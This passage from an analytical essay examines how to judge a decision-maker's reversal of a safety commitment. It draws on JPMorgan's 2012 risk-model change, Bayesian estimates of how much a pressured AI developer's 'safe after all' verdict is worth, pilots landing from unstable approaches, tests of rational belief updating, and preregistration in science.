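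The CIO's VaR limit was $95 million and the limit for the whole bank was $125 million. Under the bank's rules, reproduced in the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a unit over its limit had to start cutting its exposure immediately unless everyone responsible for the limit approved a one-off exception. In mid-January the CIO exceeded its limit for four days in a row and pushed the whole bank over its limit as well (Metrick, *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, 2019). Staff explained in an internal email that VaR had risen steadily since the end of December because the traders had been adding positions to balance the portfolio. The new fact about the hazard was therefore that it had grown.

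The bank granted the exception, and its chief executive, Jamie Dimon, approved a temporary rise in the bank-wide limit to $140 million. The email asking for his approval mentioned that a new VaR model would cut the CIO's figure by 44%, to $57 million. The CIO had been developing this model since the previous year. One email in January advised colleagues to "keep the pressure on our friends in Model Validation", who had to approve the model. Another, about the figures for 26 January, estimated that the new model would lower the CIO's VaR from more than $115 million to about $76 million, and added that "limit issues should therefore cease" from Monday.

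They did cease. The bank approved the model on 30 January and applied it to the figures for the 27th. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, the CIO's VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million. The bank-wide figure fell by $53 million in a day, to $108 million, and an internal email attributed the drop to the new model. Meanwhile the portfolio's net size, measured by the face value of the debt that the contracts covered, grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion three months later.

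The reviewers had noticed some of the model's weaknesses. In a draft assessment, they described its manual, spreadsheet-based process as "error prone", but told the CIO to go ahead and asked it to re-examine the quality of its data. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported from the task force's findings that the man who built the model had never built a VaR model before, and that the CIO had refused him the support he asked for. The reviewers had approved the model partly because the CIO planned to automate the process, as they had said it should, but they discovered after the losses that it never had.

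They also found mistakes in the arithmetic. To measure how far a rate had moved, the modeller meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates. *The Importance of Excel* (2013) quotes the task force's finding that "the spreadsheet divided by their sum instead of their average". If a rate goes from 100 to 110, dividing the change of 10 by the average, 105, gives about 9.5%, while dividing it by the sum, 210, gives about 4.8%. The task force thought this had probably halved the measured volatility and lowered the VaR, but could not say how much the VaR had fallen.

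In May the bank replaced the new model with the old one. Under the old model, the CIO's average VaR for the first quarter was $129 million, not the $67 million the bank had reported, and the figure for the end of March was $186 million, nearly twice the CIO's limit, according to Treasury & Risk's *Iksil Took Big Risks for Years* (2012). The portfolio eventually lost at least $6.2 billion.

It is less clear how much of that loss a sound model would have prevented. Dimon had already granted one exception and might have granted more. Since mid-January, the CIO had also been over a separate limit on how much the portfolio's value could change when credit spreads, the extra interest that riskier borrowers pay, moved by a hundredth of a percentage point. When somebody pointed this out in February, a colleague replied that they did not remember the limit and that it needed to be recast anyway. The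 new VaR model removed one reason to stop, but the CIO was paying little attention to the others.

### What an honest change of instrument would have looked like

Banks need to improve their risk models, and a rule against ever changing one would lock in any mistakes in the first version. An honest change would at least have begun before the breach. Here JPMorgan has a partial defence, since a week before the breach an email about the figures for 9 January already expressed hope that the new model would be approved. But the CIO knew what the new model would do to its VaR before the reviewers had approved it, and it pressed them to hurry. The task force found some evidence that they sped up as a result and may have been more willing to overlook the model's flaws. It would have been safer to fix both the design and the approval date before anyone knew whether the new model would raise or lower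 VaR.

The bank could also have run the two models side by side. Lesley Daniels Webster, a former head of market risk at JPMorgan, told Treasury & Risk that new models usually run in parallel with old ones for about three months before anyone relies on them. The CIO could see a gap of about $40 million between the two models' figures for the same day in January, but it had no independently tested explanation for the gap. During a parallel run, the old model should govern the limit. If that model exaggerates the risk, the unit must sell positions it could safely keep. The bank could already deal with that through one-off exceptions, which are temporary and carry the name of whoever approves them.

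Checking against past data would have been especially informative, because anyone can count how often losses exceed the VaR figure. If the 95% figure is right, they should do so on about 5% of days. Suppose daily profits and losses follow a bell curve centred on zero with standard deviation σ. The correct VaR is then about 1.64σ. If a model reports half of that, 0.82σ, losses will exceed its figure on about 20% of days. Over three months, or about 63 trading days, losses should exceed the correct figure about three times and the halved one about thirteen times. Real losses have more extreme days than a bell curve and tend to cluster, but a gap that wide would be hard to put down to chance.

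The count is only as reliable as the loss figures, and the CIO's figures were poor. In April, staff elsewhere in the bank complained that the CIO's traders had valued their positions at the most favourable prices they could defend, which made the daily losses look smaller. Any model tested against those losses would have looked more accurate than it was. The task force found that the reviewers had in any case required only limited testing on past data and had not questioned the results enough. A reliable test would have used prices from outside the trading desk. The reviewers could have insisted on those prices, because their own draft had raised doubts about the data.

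The people who approve the change should have no stake in the reading. JPMorgan's model reviewers did not work for the CIO, which was better than letting the traders approve their own model, but evidently the CIO could still pressure them. CFO reported that some risk managers inside the CIO did not consider themselves independent enough to challenge its practices. The CIO's new chief risk officer was still learning the job while the traders built up the positions.

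Even if the new model is sound, the bank still has to decide what to do about the limit. If the new model gives half the old VaR for the same portfolio, keeping the limit at $95 million lets the traders hold roughly twice as much. Whether the bank should allow that depends on why it chose $95 million. If it had decided that it could tolerate losing that much on one day in twenty, and the old model overstated losses, then the traders should have had more room all along. But the bank may instead have looked at a portfolio it was comfortable with, seen that the old model gave it a VaR of about $80 million, and set the limit a little above that. In that case it should have lowered the limit in proportion to the VaR, to about $48 million. Otherwise the new model would let the traders take more risk without anyone having argued that they should. When the new model took effect, the bank-wide limit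 was $125 million, the same as before the breach.

Finally, whoever relies on the measurement needs to know that it has changed. JPMorgan's first-quarter results in April gave the lower VaR without mentioning the new model. The bank later told the US securities regulator that it had not been obliged to disclose an "interim change" that it had reversed before its quarterly filing in May, according to Better Markets' *JPMorgan Tells SEC New VaR Model Didn't Require Prior Disclosure*. Even if that was so, investors could not question a change they did not know about. The bank handled a later change better. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* (2013) records that in April 2013 the bank announced another new model for the same derivatives, at least the fourth since January 2012. It gave a reason, consistency with similar products elsewhere in the bank, and the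 change had little effect on the VaR.

### How much suspicion timing justifies

Dimon explained in May 2012 that banks change their models all the time. "We're always trying to get them better than they were before," Institutional Investor's *J.P. Morgan's Trading Debacle* quotes him as saying. That was true, and it is the main reason not to treat convenient timing as proof of compromised judgment. Some improvements coincide with a breach by chance, and others follow because the breach made somebody check the model. Similarly, people tend to inspect a smoke alarm when it goes off while they are making toast, and they are often right to conclude that it is too sensitive.

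A change that arrives when the decider needs it still warrants suspicion. *Strategic under reporting of bank risk*, by Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, notes that regulators use banks' own VaR figures to set the banks' capital requirements, and that banks have a good deal of discretion over the assumptions behind those figures. A bank close to its minimum therefore has an incentive to report less risk. The paper found that in the quarter after a bank's capital fell, its trading losses exceeded its own VaR figures more often. This pattern across banks cannot establish that any particular change of model was dishonest.

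A more telling sign is whether the decider examines welcome and unwelcome results equally hard. The CIO closely checked a model that showed alarming losses, after accepting a more reassuring one with little scrutiny. In March 2012, two months after the CIO adopted the VaR model that halved its measured risk, another group at the bank used a different model to estimate extreme losses in order to set capital. The new figures were two to three times higher than before, and a CIO email said they looked "like garbage". The other group attributed a related rise in the bank's capital requirement to a $33 billion increase in the CIO's positions, and the CIO disputed the number. The other group's model put the extreme loss at roughly $6 billion, while the CIO thought it was far below $2 billion. The portfolio went on to lose slightly more than $6 billion, though the close match is partly luck, since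 the model was estimating a very unlikely loss rather than predicting the outcome.

Uneven distrust of this kind can mislead even when every correction it produces is valid. Staff who look for faults only when a safety test suggests danger may find real ones and correct them honestly, but they leave in place the faults that made other models look safe. To catch this, a reviewer has to ask for the results the decider did not question and check some of them.

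A reviewer cannot tell whether a reason is true from why somebody gave it. The timing of JPMorgan's new model was a reason to check the spreadsheet, but only checking it could show that the formula was wrong. If the formula had been right and the old model had badly overstated risk, the CIO would have had the same motive and sent the same emails, and the bank would have been right to change models. A convenient reason that passes these checks should count as much as an inconvenient one. Often, though, the decision comes due before anyone can finish checking, and whoever judges the reversal then needs some idea of how often reasons like this one turn out to be true.

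## Estimating how far to trust a reversal

When a decider concludes that something is safe after all, an outsider can treat that conclusion as evidence. Its strength depends on how much more often the decider would reach that conclusion if the thing were safe than if it were not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how to combine those two rates.

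### What a verdict of "safe after all" is worth

Suppose a developer has treated a model as over a capability threshold and now concludes that it is safe. The figures in this example are invented. Before hearing the verdict, an informed outsider would put the chance that the model is safe at 30%. The developer clears 90% of safe models. Its false-clearance rate, the share of unsafe models it clears, is 10% when it is under no pressure and 50% when a launch is close.

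Out of 100 such models, 30 are safe and 70 are not. Without pressure, the developer clears 27 of the safe models and 7 of the unsafe ones, so 27 of its 34 clearances are right, or 79%. Under pressure, it clears the same 27 safe models but 35 unsafe ones, so only 27 of 62 clearances are right, or 44%. In general, if p is the chance of safety before the verdict, s is the share of safe cases that the decider clears, and f is the false-clearance rate, then

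P(safe | cleared) = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f).

The developer may be equally sincere and give the same reasons with or without pressure. Its verdict is weaker evidence under pressure because it would often have reached that verdict whether or not it was right.

A verdict reached under pressure is still evidence. It raises the chance that the model is safe from 30% to 44%, and ignoring it altogether would be the dogmatist's mistake. But getting better at recognising safe models would do little to strengthen that evidence. Even if the developer cleared every safe model, its verdict under pressure would raise the chance to only 46%. It is more useful to ask how often the developer would have cleared a model like this one if the model had been dangerous.

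An outsider also has to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If the developer's test results have already persuaded the outsider to raise the 30%, the outsider should not raise it again just because the developer found those results persuasive too. The developer's verdict is further evidence only if the developer knows or has noticed something that the outsider has missed.

### When a fixed rule beats discretion

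Whether 79% is high enough depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose, again with invented figures, that wrongly proceeding does 3 units of harm, needless delay does 1, and a correct decision does none. If q is the chance that proceeding is safe, the expected harm is 3(1 − q) for proceeding and q for holding. Proceeding has the lower expected harm when q is above 75%, so the unpressured verdict justifies it and the pressured one does not.

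The same figures can be used to decide whether to give the developer discretion in the first place. Always holding has an average loss of 0.30, because it needlessly delays the 30% of models that are safe. With discretion, the average loss is 0.03 from safe models that the developer fails to clear (0.3 × 0.1 × 1), plus 2.1f from clearing a fraction f of the unsafe ones (0.7 × f × 3). The total is 0.24 without pressure and 1.08 with it. The two policies have the same average loss when 0.03 + 2.1f = 0.30, which makes f about 13%. At that rate, a model the developer judges safe has a 75% chance of being safe, and at any higher rate the verdict is not worth acting on.

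In this example, discretion saves only 0.06 when the developer is free of pressure but adds 0.78 when the developer is under pressure. Someone who can't tell which is the case should allow discretion only if they are at least 93% sure that pressure has not affected the developer's judgment. One way to lower f is to require an independent reviewer to agree, provided the reviewer would not make the same mistakes.

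The 13% limit depends heavily on the other figures. The table gives the false-clearance rate above which discretion leads to greater losses than always holding, for a decider who clears 90% of safe cases. The loss from needless delay is set at 1 throughout.

| Cost of wrongly proceeding | 10% chance of safety beforehand | 30% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 39% | 90% |
| 3 | 3% | 13% | 30% |
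| 10 | 1% | 4% | 9% |

If wrongly proceeding and needlessly delaying are equally bad, and the model has an even chance of being safe, even the pressured developer's verdict is worth following. If wrongly proceeding is ten times as bad, even the unpressured developer should not have discretion at any of these starting probabilities. A catastrophe could be far more than ten times as bad as a needless delay, and then the decider would have to be someone who would almost never clear an unsafe model.

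A decider under pressure can also talk itself into different estimates. A developer might come to think that the model had a 50% chance of being safe all along, and that delay would do as much harm as a mistaken release. It would then conclude that a verdict reached under pressure raises the chance of safety to 64%, which is enough to justify going ahead. Somebody should therefore write down the starting chance and the harms of delay and mistaken release before the verdict arrives.

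### Where real error rates come from

Estimating a false-clearance rate requires a set of cases that really were unsafe and a record of how many the decider cleared. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 13% would take 22 unsafe cases without a single false clearance. AI developers have not made nearly enough of these decisions, and they often can't tell whether a given model was unsafe. If they withhold a model, they can't observe whether its release would have been harmless, and a model they release may be dangerous even though nobody has misused it yet.

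Airline pilots make a comparable decision often enough for other people to count the results. By the last part of its descent, an airliner should be lined up with the runway, at the right speed and rate of descent, with its flaps and landing gear set. If it is not, the approach is unstable. Flight Safety Foundation guidelines set the response in advance. If an approach becomes unstable below 1,000 feet in poor visibility, or below 500 feet in good visibility, the crew should immediately go around, which means breaking off the landing and climbing away. Such a rule has to overcome an unconscious bias towards continuing with a plan after conditions have changed. A safety alert that the Foundation has reported on describes this bias and includes the instruction never to try to "save" an unstable approach.

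*Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), the Foundation's main study of the problem, reported that 3.5% to 4% of approaches were unstable and that 95% to 97% of the crews flying them still landed. A couple of airlines told the project that their crews complied with go-around policy nearly 100% of the time, so landing from an unstable approach does not seem inevitable.

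The exact rate depends on the definition of "unstable". Most airline policies require a go-around if an aircraft exceeds any one limit, but Blajev and Curtis note that many airlines' monitoring programmes report only approaches that exceed more than one. Data4Safety's *Guidance for Identifying Unstable Approach with Flight Data* (2022) gives a definition that European experts tested on about 1.4 million flights. It requires three milder deviations above 500 feet but only one below it. Crews may therefore break their airline's go-around rule on approaches that monitoring programmes don't count as unstable.

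### What the pilots thought they were doing

The Presage Group, which carried out the research for Blajev and Curtis, surveyed 2,340 pilots. About half had both landed from an unstable approach and gone around from one in the previous five years, and the researchers randomly assigned these pilots to recall one event or the other. Pilots recalling a landing gave an average rating of 2.36 on a six-point scale of how risky and unmanageable the instability had seemed, while those recalling a go-around averaged 4.20.

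The pilots who had landed tended to agree afterwards that they should not have made that decision, averaging 4.15 out of 6 against 1.43 for those who had gone around, even though most of their landings had been normal. They also considered their companies' limits unrealistic. Blajev and Curtis suggest that this view of the limits may partly be a rationalization, which pilots then carry into their next unstable approach.

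Few of these pilots thought that pressure had influenced them. On a four-point scale, those recalling a landing rated commercial pressure 1.60 on average and pressure from their company 1.25. Pilots would answer this way if they had been under no pressure or if pressure had affected their judgment without their noticing. Their colleagues' actions may have mattered more. Among pilots who went around, 56% recalled somebody prompting the crew to do so, compared with 13% of those who landed.

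Part of the difference in perceived risk may reflect a real difference in risk. Random assignment evened out differences between pilots but not between events, and the approaches that ended in a go-around more often involved wind shear, poor visibility or a slippery runway. The pilots were also recalling events from about three years earlier and knew the outcomes.

The 97% can set a minimum for the false-clearance rate, but it isn't the rate itself, because some unstable approaches are safe to continue. If crews go around on 3 of every 100 unstable approaches, and 10 of the 100 are too dangerous to continue (an invented figure), then crews must land from at least 7 of those 10. If only 3 are too dangerous, crews might go around on exactly those 3, though the pilots' own regrets make that hard to believe.

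### Why good outcomes teach the wrong lesson

The danger of these landings is harder to estimate. Blajev and Curtis state in their summary that going around could prevent 54% of all accidents, which is 83% of the 65% that happen during approach and landing. But they describe the 83% as the share of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, that a go-around would have prevented. Excursions made up only 33% of accidents, so 83% of them is about 27% of all accidents. Elsewhere in the report they cite an analysis that puts the preventable share of all approach and landing accidents above 80%, which would support the 54%, but they also call these studies somewhat subjective.

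The accident figures suggest that unstable approaches are more dangerous than stable ones. In the Foundation's study of runway excursions, 48% of landing excursions followed an unstable approach. If about 4% of all landings follow one, an excursion is more than twenty times as likely after an unstable approach as after a stable one. Kaya, in *Exploring unstable approaches in aviation utilising functional resonance analysis method*, cites an airline industry figure that 16% of all approach and landing accidents between 2012 and 2016 involved an unstable approach. With the same 4% estimate, these accidents would be nearly five times as likely after an unstable approach. Both ratios are rough, since the accident investigators and the people counting approaches may have defined "unstable" differently.

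A person can take a much larger risk without noticing it. Suppose, with invented figures, that one unstable landing in 10,000 ends in an accident, ten times the rate for stable ones. A pilot who has made 200 unstable landings still has a 98% chance of never having had an accident in one. If unstable landings were no more dangerous than stable ones, the chance would be 99.8%. A clean record is almost equally likely either way, so it is almost no evidence of which is true. But to the pilot it will probably feel like 200 pieces of evidence that the limit is too strict. Blajev and Curtis call the result "normalization of deviance", which means that people come to accept a breach as normal practice. The term comes from the sociologist Diane Vaughan's work on the space shuttle disasters. A developer that has released several models without incident could make the same mistake about the risk of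 a rare catastrophe.

Someone with data on thousands of flights could correct the impression, but airline managers often didn't know the figures. The 34 managers who estimated how often crews across the industry complied put the rate at 20% on average, when it was about 3%. Managers who reported a rate from their own company's flight data gave an average of 44%, which is hard to reconcile with the industry's record unless the surveyed airlines were unusually careful. Only 128 managers took part, and Blajev and Curtis suspected that these were the more concerned ones.

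The pilots may still be right that some of the limits are too strict. Go-arounds carry risks too, and crews reported that one in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits. Blajev and Curtis accepted that the existing criteria could force go-arounds from very low-risk approaches, and recommended limits that account for conditions such as wind and the state of the runway. An airline can make that change between flights using data from many crews, whereas a pilot who decides at 400 feet that the limit is unrealistic has much less evidence and only seconds to consider it.

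### Testing a series of judgments

Without any record of outcomes, one can still check whether a decider's confidence changed over time in the way that a rational person's would. A rational forecaster's changes of mind are not predictable in direction. Anyone who expects to be more confident next week that a model is safe already has a reason to be more confident today. If πₜ is the probability that someone gives to a claim at time t, then

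E[πₜ₊₁ | π₀, …, πₜ] = πₜ,

where E is the average over everything that might happen next. The Reflection Principle implies this for anyone who satisfies it. Mathematicians call a series with this property a martingale. The forecaster may expect a small rise most of the time, as long as a less likely but larger fall would balance it.

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, used this property to build a test that works even when nobody knows what the right beliefs would have been. They measure movement by squaring each change in belief and adding up the results. They measure uncertainty as π(1 − π), which is highest at 50% and falls to zero at certainty, and subtract the final uncertainty from the initial uncertainty to get the reduction. For a rational forecaster,

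expected movement = expected uncertainty reduction.

The proof starts with a single step, where movement minus reduction simplifies to (2πₜ − 1)(πₜ − πₜ₊₁). The first bracket is known at time t, and the second averages zero if the direction of the change is unpredictable, so the product averages zero too. People show too much movement if they keep changing their minds without becoming surer, and too little if they become very sure with little change.

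Suppose a developer's confidence that a model is safe rises from 0.40 to 0.55, 0.70 and then 0.85 over three reviews. The movement, which is the sum of the squared changes, is 3 × 0.15², or 0.0675. Uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p), falls from 0.24 to 0.1275, a reduction of 0.1125. The movement is only 60% of the reduction, and the steady climb towards the convenient answer looks suspicious.

But the equality holds only on average across all the ways the evidence might have turned out, and a single series is only one of those ways. Suppose each review might have found a fatal flaw, which would have sent the developer's confidence to zero. If a rational developer's confidence rises from 0.40 to 0.55 when the first review finds nothing, the chance of finding nothing must have been 0.40/0.55, or 73%. The same reasoning gives 79% for the second review and 82% for the third. A rational developer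 would then produce this series 47% of the time. In the other 53% of cases, a review finds the flaw, and the drop in confidence adds a lot of movement. Averaged over all outcomes, movement and reduction both come to 0.18.

Augenblick and Rabin prove that we can reject a single series as irrational for moving too much, but not for moving too little, because a rational process could easily produce a series that moves little. If a rational person starts at 50% on a question that eventually gets a definite answer, their total movement will exceed 2.69 at most 5% of the time. Going up to 90% and then swinging between 90% and 10% four times would exceed that threshold. So with a single series, the test can catch someone who keeps changing their mind, but not someone who drifts smoothly towards the answer they want.

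The test is more useful with many series. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to forecasts of 291 geopolitical events, made by 3,408 people between 2011 and 2014, and found 20% more movement than uncertainty reduction. People whose forecasts moved too much in the first half of a year tended to repeat this in the second half, which suggests a lasting habit. An algorithm's predictions of baseball games moved about 7% too little, while prices on the betting exchange Betfair moved about 5% too much.

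Other studies found patterns that may matter more for a developer near a launch. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) applied the test to a national survey of expected earnings and found more than five times as much movement as uncertainty reduction. People also revised their expectations more when an offer was higher than they had expected, which could be wishful thinking. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If developers do the same, they could change their minds too much after a run of mildly reassuring test results and too little after one serious warning.

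The bias that matters most here is drift towards the answer the forecaster wants, and the equality is poor at detecting it. The equality picks up a tendency to move towards or away from 50%, regardless of which answer the forecaster wants. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests would be better at detecting drift towards a particular answer if the investigator knows that answer in advance. When a developer hopes to release a model, the investigator knows to look for drift towards judging it safe. They could record the developer's confidence in safety at the start and end of each assessment, including those after which the developer withheld the model, and average the changes. Without bias, the average should be close to zero. If the changes had a standard deviation of 0.3, say, it would take about 36 independent assessments to distinguish an average drift of 0.1 from chance.

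Even a clear drift would show only that the early and late estimates are inconsistent, and it would take the outcomes to show which were closer to the truth. For example, a developer that deliberately starts out pessimistic, as a buffer against surprises, will tend to become more confident as the results come in, even without any rationalization.

### The Martingale Score

Large numbers of series are easier to get from language models than from people. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had six models reason about forecasting questions, contested opinions from the online forum r/ChangeMyView, and whether a conference should accept particular papers. A separate model read the reasoning and rated, from 0 to 1, how strongly it supported the claim at each step. The researchers then fitted the equation

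change in belief = β₀ + β₁ × earlier belief + error.

The Martingale Score is β₁, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive score means that the more strongly a model believed a claim at first, the more its belief tended to rise, which He and colleagues call belief entrenchment. When the models reasoned step by step on their own, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, instructions and subject. It averaged about 0.04 for forecasting and 0.10 for contested opinions. With a score of 0.10, a model that starts at 0.8 gains 0.04 more at each step than one that starts at 0.4, so the effect can build over a long chain of reasoning.

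Instructing the models to think critically barely changed the average score, which was 0.072 with that instruction and 0.075 with none. Similarly, Babcock and Loewenstein's students did not correct their own estimates after reading about the bias. Having two copies of a model argue opposite sides worked better on forecasting questions, where none of the 18 scores differed reliably from zero, but on the other two subjects it often left the score positive. In forecasting, scores further from zero also went with less accurate predictions, but He and colleagues did not establish the same link for the decisions about papers.

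These models are now several generations old, and the study measured only the beliefs they expressed. A model might settle on an answer early but write tentatively at first and more firmly later, which would look like entrenchment even if its view never changed. Random errors in the ratings are a less likely explanation, because if the first rating is too high by chance, the next will tend to be lower, which pushes the score below zero.

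The Martingale Score also leaves out β₀, the part of the change that does not depend on the earlier belief. A developer whose confidence in safety rose by 0.1 in every assessment, wherever it started, would score zero, although one would expect commercial pressure to cause this kind of drift. Anyone using this method on a developer should therefore also look at the average change. Asking assessors to record their confidence before and after each test would also give a larger sample, since a developer runs tests much more often than it makes decisions about thresholds.

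## Stating in advance which reasons would count

Before the pressure arrives, someone making a commitment can write down which findings would justify reversing it, how to measure them, and who will decide whether they have appeared. If Ulysses had told his crew to untie him from the mast whenever two of them saw smoke, he would not have needed to persuade them, however persuasive the Sirens made him.

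If a list of reasons that would justify a change of mind names a finding but not how to measure it, the decider can choose the measure later. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office did this when it adopted a new model that brought it back under its risk limit. If the list doesn't say who will judge the evidence, the person tempted to break the commitment decides whether ambiguous evidence counts.

### Why it matters when someone chose the criterion

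Suppose a developer could cite any of five tests as grounds for clearing a model, and each test on its own clears 90% of safe models and 10% of unsafe ones. These are the rates of the unpressured developer in the earlier example, whose verdict raised the chance of safety from 30% to 79%. A developer that names one of the five tests beforehand gives a verdict of that strength. If it instead runs all five and cites whichever one the model passes, and the tests err independently, the chance that an unsafe model passes at least one is

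1 − 0.9⁵ = 41%.

Nearly every safe model passes at least one too, so the verdict now raises the chance of safety only to 51%.

Statisticians disagree about whether it matters in itself that a claim was made before the results were known. On a Bayesian view, a result supports a claim equally well whenever somebody thought of the claim, and the harm comes from leaving out the other four results. Someone who knew that the model had passed one test and failed four would put the chance that it was safe below 0.1%. Error statisticians ask how often the whole procedure would clear an unsafe model, so for them the freedom to choose which result to count is itself a defect. *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026), a post on the Error Statistics blog, argues for their view. It endorses the spread of preregistration, in which researchers record their plan publicly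 before they see the data, from medical trials to the social sciences.

Someone judging a reversal mostly doesn't need to settle this dispute, because either a complete record of the tests or a criterion fixed beforehand would solve the problem. The fixed criterion is easier to check, because anyone can look up the date on a document, but it is hard to confirm that a company has disclosed every test it ran.

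### What committing to criteria does to judgment

People who choose criteria after seeing the options often choose ones that suit the answer they already favour. Eric Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen (2005) studied this in *Constructed Criteria* by asking people to assess applicants for police chief. Some applicants were streetwise but had little formal education, others were well educated but not streetwise, and the researchers varied whether the applicant was a man or a woman. Participants favoured the men by treating whichever credentials the man had as the ones the job required, although they did not see the men as tougher or better educated than women with the same record. When the job was professor of women's studies, participants favoured women in the same way. In the last experiment, the discrimination disappeared among participants who had to commit to the hiring criteria before they learned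 the applicant's gender.

*Creative destruction in science* (Tierney, Hardy and colleagues, 2020), with Uhlmann among the researchers, repeated the police chief study with a much larger sample and did not find the original bias. Male evaluators instead favoured the women, especially when the researchers had first made the evaluators feel objective. Attitudes may have changed in fifteen years, or participants may have guessed what the study was about and tried not to look sexist. People who considered themselves highly objective still tended to adopt criteria that helped one sex, but this time the criteria helped women. The replication did not include the experiment in which people committed to criteria first, so the most relevant result still comes from a single small study from 2005.

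Better evidence comes from a doctoral thesis, *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs*. Ebersole (2019) gave people scientific studies that compared children in day care with children at home. Some studies assigned children at random, and others matched similar children statistically. Before seeing the results, some participants had to say which method they considered more valid. People who had not committed thought less of a study when its findings contradicted what they already believed. Those who had committed did not, and they also changed their beliefs more in response to the evidence. The commitment worked even though it was imposed, whereas Saccardo and Serra-Garcia's advisers benefited from seeing the evidence first only if they had chosen to.

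Committing to criteria first reduced the influence of prior belief, but wishful thinking may be a different problem. Tierney and colleagues reanalysed Ebersole's data, looking at people who thought home care was better but used day care or expected to. These people wanted the research to favour day care, yet they judged the studies by what they already believed. Because desire didn't affect their judgments, the data couldn't show whether committing first would reduce its influence. A developer's staff near a launch may well believe and hope that their model is safe, in which case the thesis gives some reason to expect that fixing criteria in advance would help. It gives much less reason to expect this for a team that privately fears the model is dangerous and wants to release it regardless.

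It also matters what people commit to. Falk and Zimmermann (2018), in *Information Processing and Commitment*, found that asking people to write down a first estimate before they received more information made their final beliefs less accurate. People wanted to be consistent, so they neglected evidence that challenged the estimate. Ebersole's finding seems to conflict with this, since people who predicted their score on a hard anagram task beforehand revised their view of their verbal ability more than people who reported a prediction afterwards. The difference may be that the anagram score showed plainly whether the prediction was right, whereas mixed evidence lets people keep defending their first estimate. For a developer, this suggests recording "we will accept this result as showing that the model is below the threshold" rather than "we think the model is over the threshold", because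 the second statement gives the people who made it a position to defend.

### Heart trials before and after registration

Medical researchers have tried advance criteria on a much larger scale. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. The US government's public register of trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000 and required researchers to declare their main outcome. Researchers had registered all of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, before publishing the results.

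The most direct sign that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the one their investigators had declared. If the investigators had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, about half of the later trials might have counted as successes, close to the earlier 57%.

Still, the drop from 57% to 8% probably exaggerates the effect of registration. All of the later trials were registered and none of the earlier ones were, so anything else that changed around 2000 could have contributed. Kaplan and Irvin say that their study cannot establish the cause. They rule out tougher comparisons as an explanation, since 60% of the earlier trials and 64% of the later ones tested the treatment against a placebo. They are less sure about ruling out improvements in ordinary heart care, which left new treatments less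 room to help. The institute also became much more involved in designing and running its trials.

The trials changed too. More than half of the earlier ones measured something like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug can improve without preventing any heart attacks, while only four of the later ones did. This does not explain the drop, because it also appears among the listed trials that counted deaths, heart attacks, strokes or other clinical events, where roughly 7 of the 14 earlier trials showed a benefit, against 1 of the 21 later ones. The choice of treatments may explain more. Seven of the later trials tested hormones or antioxidant vitamins, which mostly failed to help the heart despite early promise.

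Many of these trials were also registered late. Eighteen of the 25 had started before 2000, so their investigators cannot have used the register when designing them. The trials were registered before publication, which limits what researchers can report but does not prove that nobody had seen any data by then.

*Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* found that 33 of 120 very large trials (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome. Compared with that rate, the earlier heart trials did unusually well and the later ones unusually badly, and some of the gap may be chance. Other fields show a difference in the same direction. *Registration and reporting characteristics of trials investigating exercise therapy*, a review of exercise after knee replacement, found smaller effects in trials that had registered before they began. An earlier study of reviews across medicine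 found the same. But the registered knee trials were also better run in other ways, so early registration may partly reflect how careful the researchers were.

### When scientists depart from their plans

Researchers who preregister a study usually depart from their plan. In *Comparing dream to reality*, Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021) checked 27 studies that the journal *Psychological Science* had published with a preregistration badge. Two followed their plans exactly. Of the other 25, one disclosed every departure, fifteen disclosed only some, and nine disclosed none. *A systematic review of pre-registration in autism research journals* found that four papers, or 28% of its sample, either kept to the plan or disclosed every change. The review gives the equivalent figure for the earlier psychology studies as 18%, but Claesen and colleagues' counts give 3 in 27, or 11%.

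Fear probably explains some of this silence. According to the *Survey on attitudes and experiences regarding preregistration in psychological research*, 45% of researchers who had never preregistered worried that departing from a plan would make their study less credible, and 17% of those who had preregistered said this had happened to them. If readers treat every admitted change as misconduct, they give researchers a reason to hide changes, including good ones. An AI developer would have the same reason to hide changes to its safety rules if critics treated every amendment as a betrayal.

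A plan that people may openly depart from is the closest thing to a worked-out answer to the objection that commitments are too rigid. Lakens (2024), in *When and How to Deviate From a Preregistration*, describes five situations in which a researcher might have to depart from a plan. Something unforeseen happens, such as a hospital closing halfway through a trial. The plan contains an error, such as a wrong formula. The plan leaves something out, such as what to do about patients who drop out. The data violate an untested assumption, such as that measurements would follow a bell curve. Or a background belief the test relied on turns out to be false, as when a thermometer proves faulty.

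None of these automatically makes a departure acceptable. Lakens asks how the change affects the validity of the conclusion and the severity of the test, which is roughly how likely the test was to expose the claim as false if it was false. Suppose a developer finds that a quarter of the questions in a biology test have wrong answers in the marking key. Correcting the key makes the test more valid, and the test stays as severe as before if whoever corrects it hasn't seen the model's answers. If staff instead look through the questions the model got right and find reasons to strike some out, each deletion may be defensible, but a dangerous model now has a much better chance of passing.

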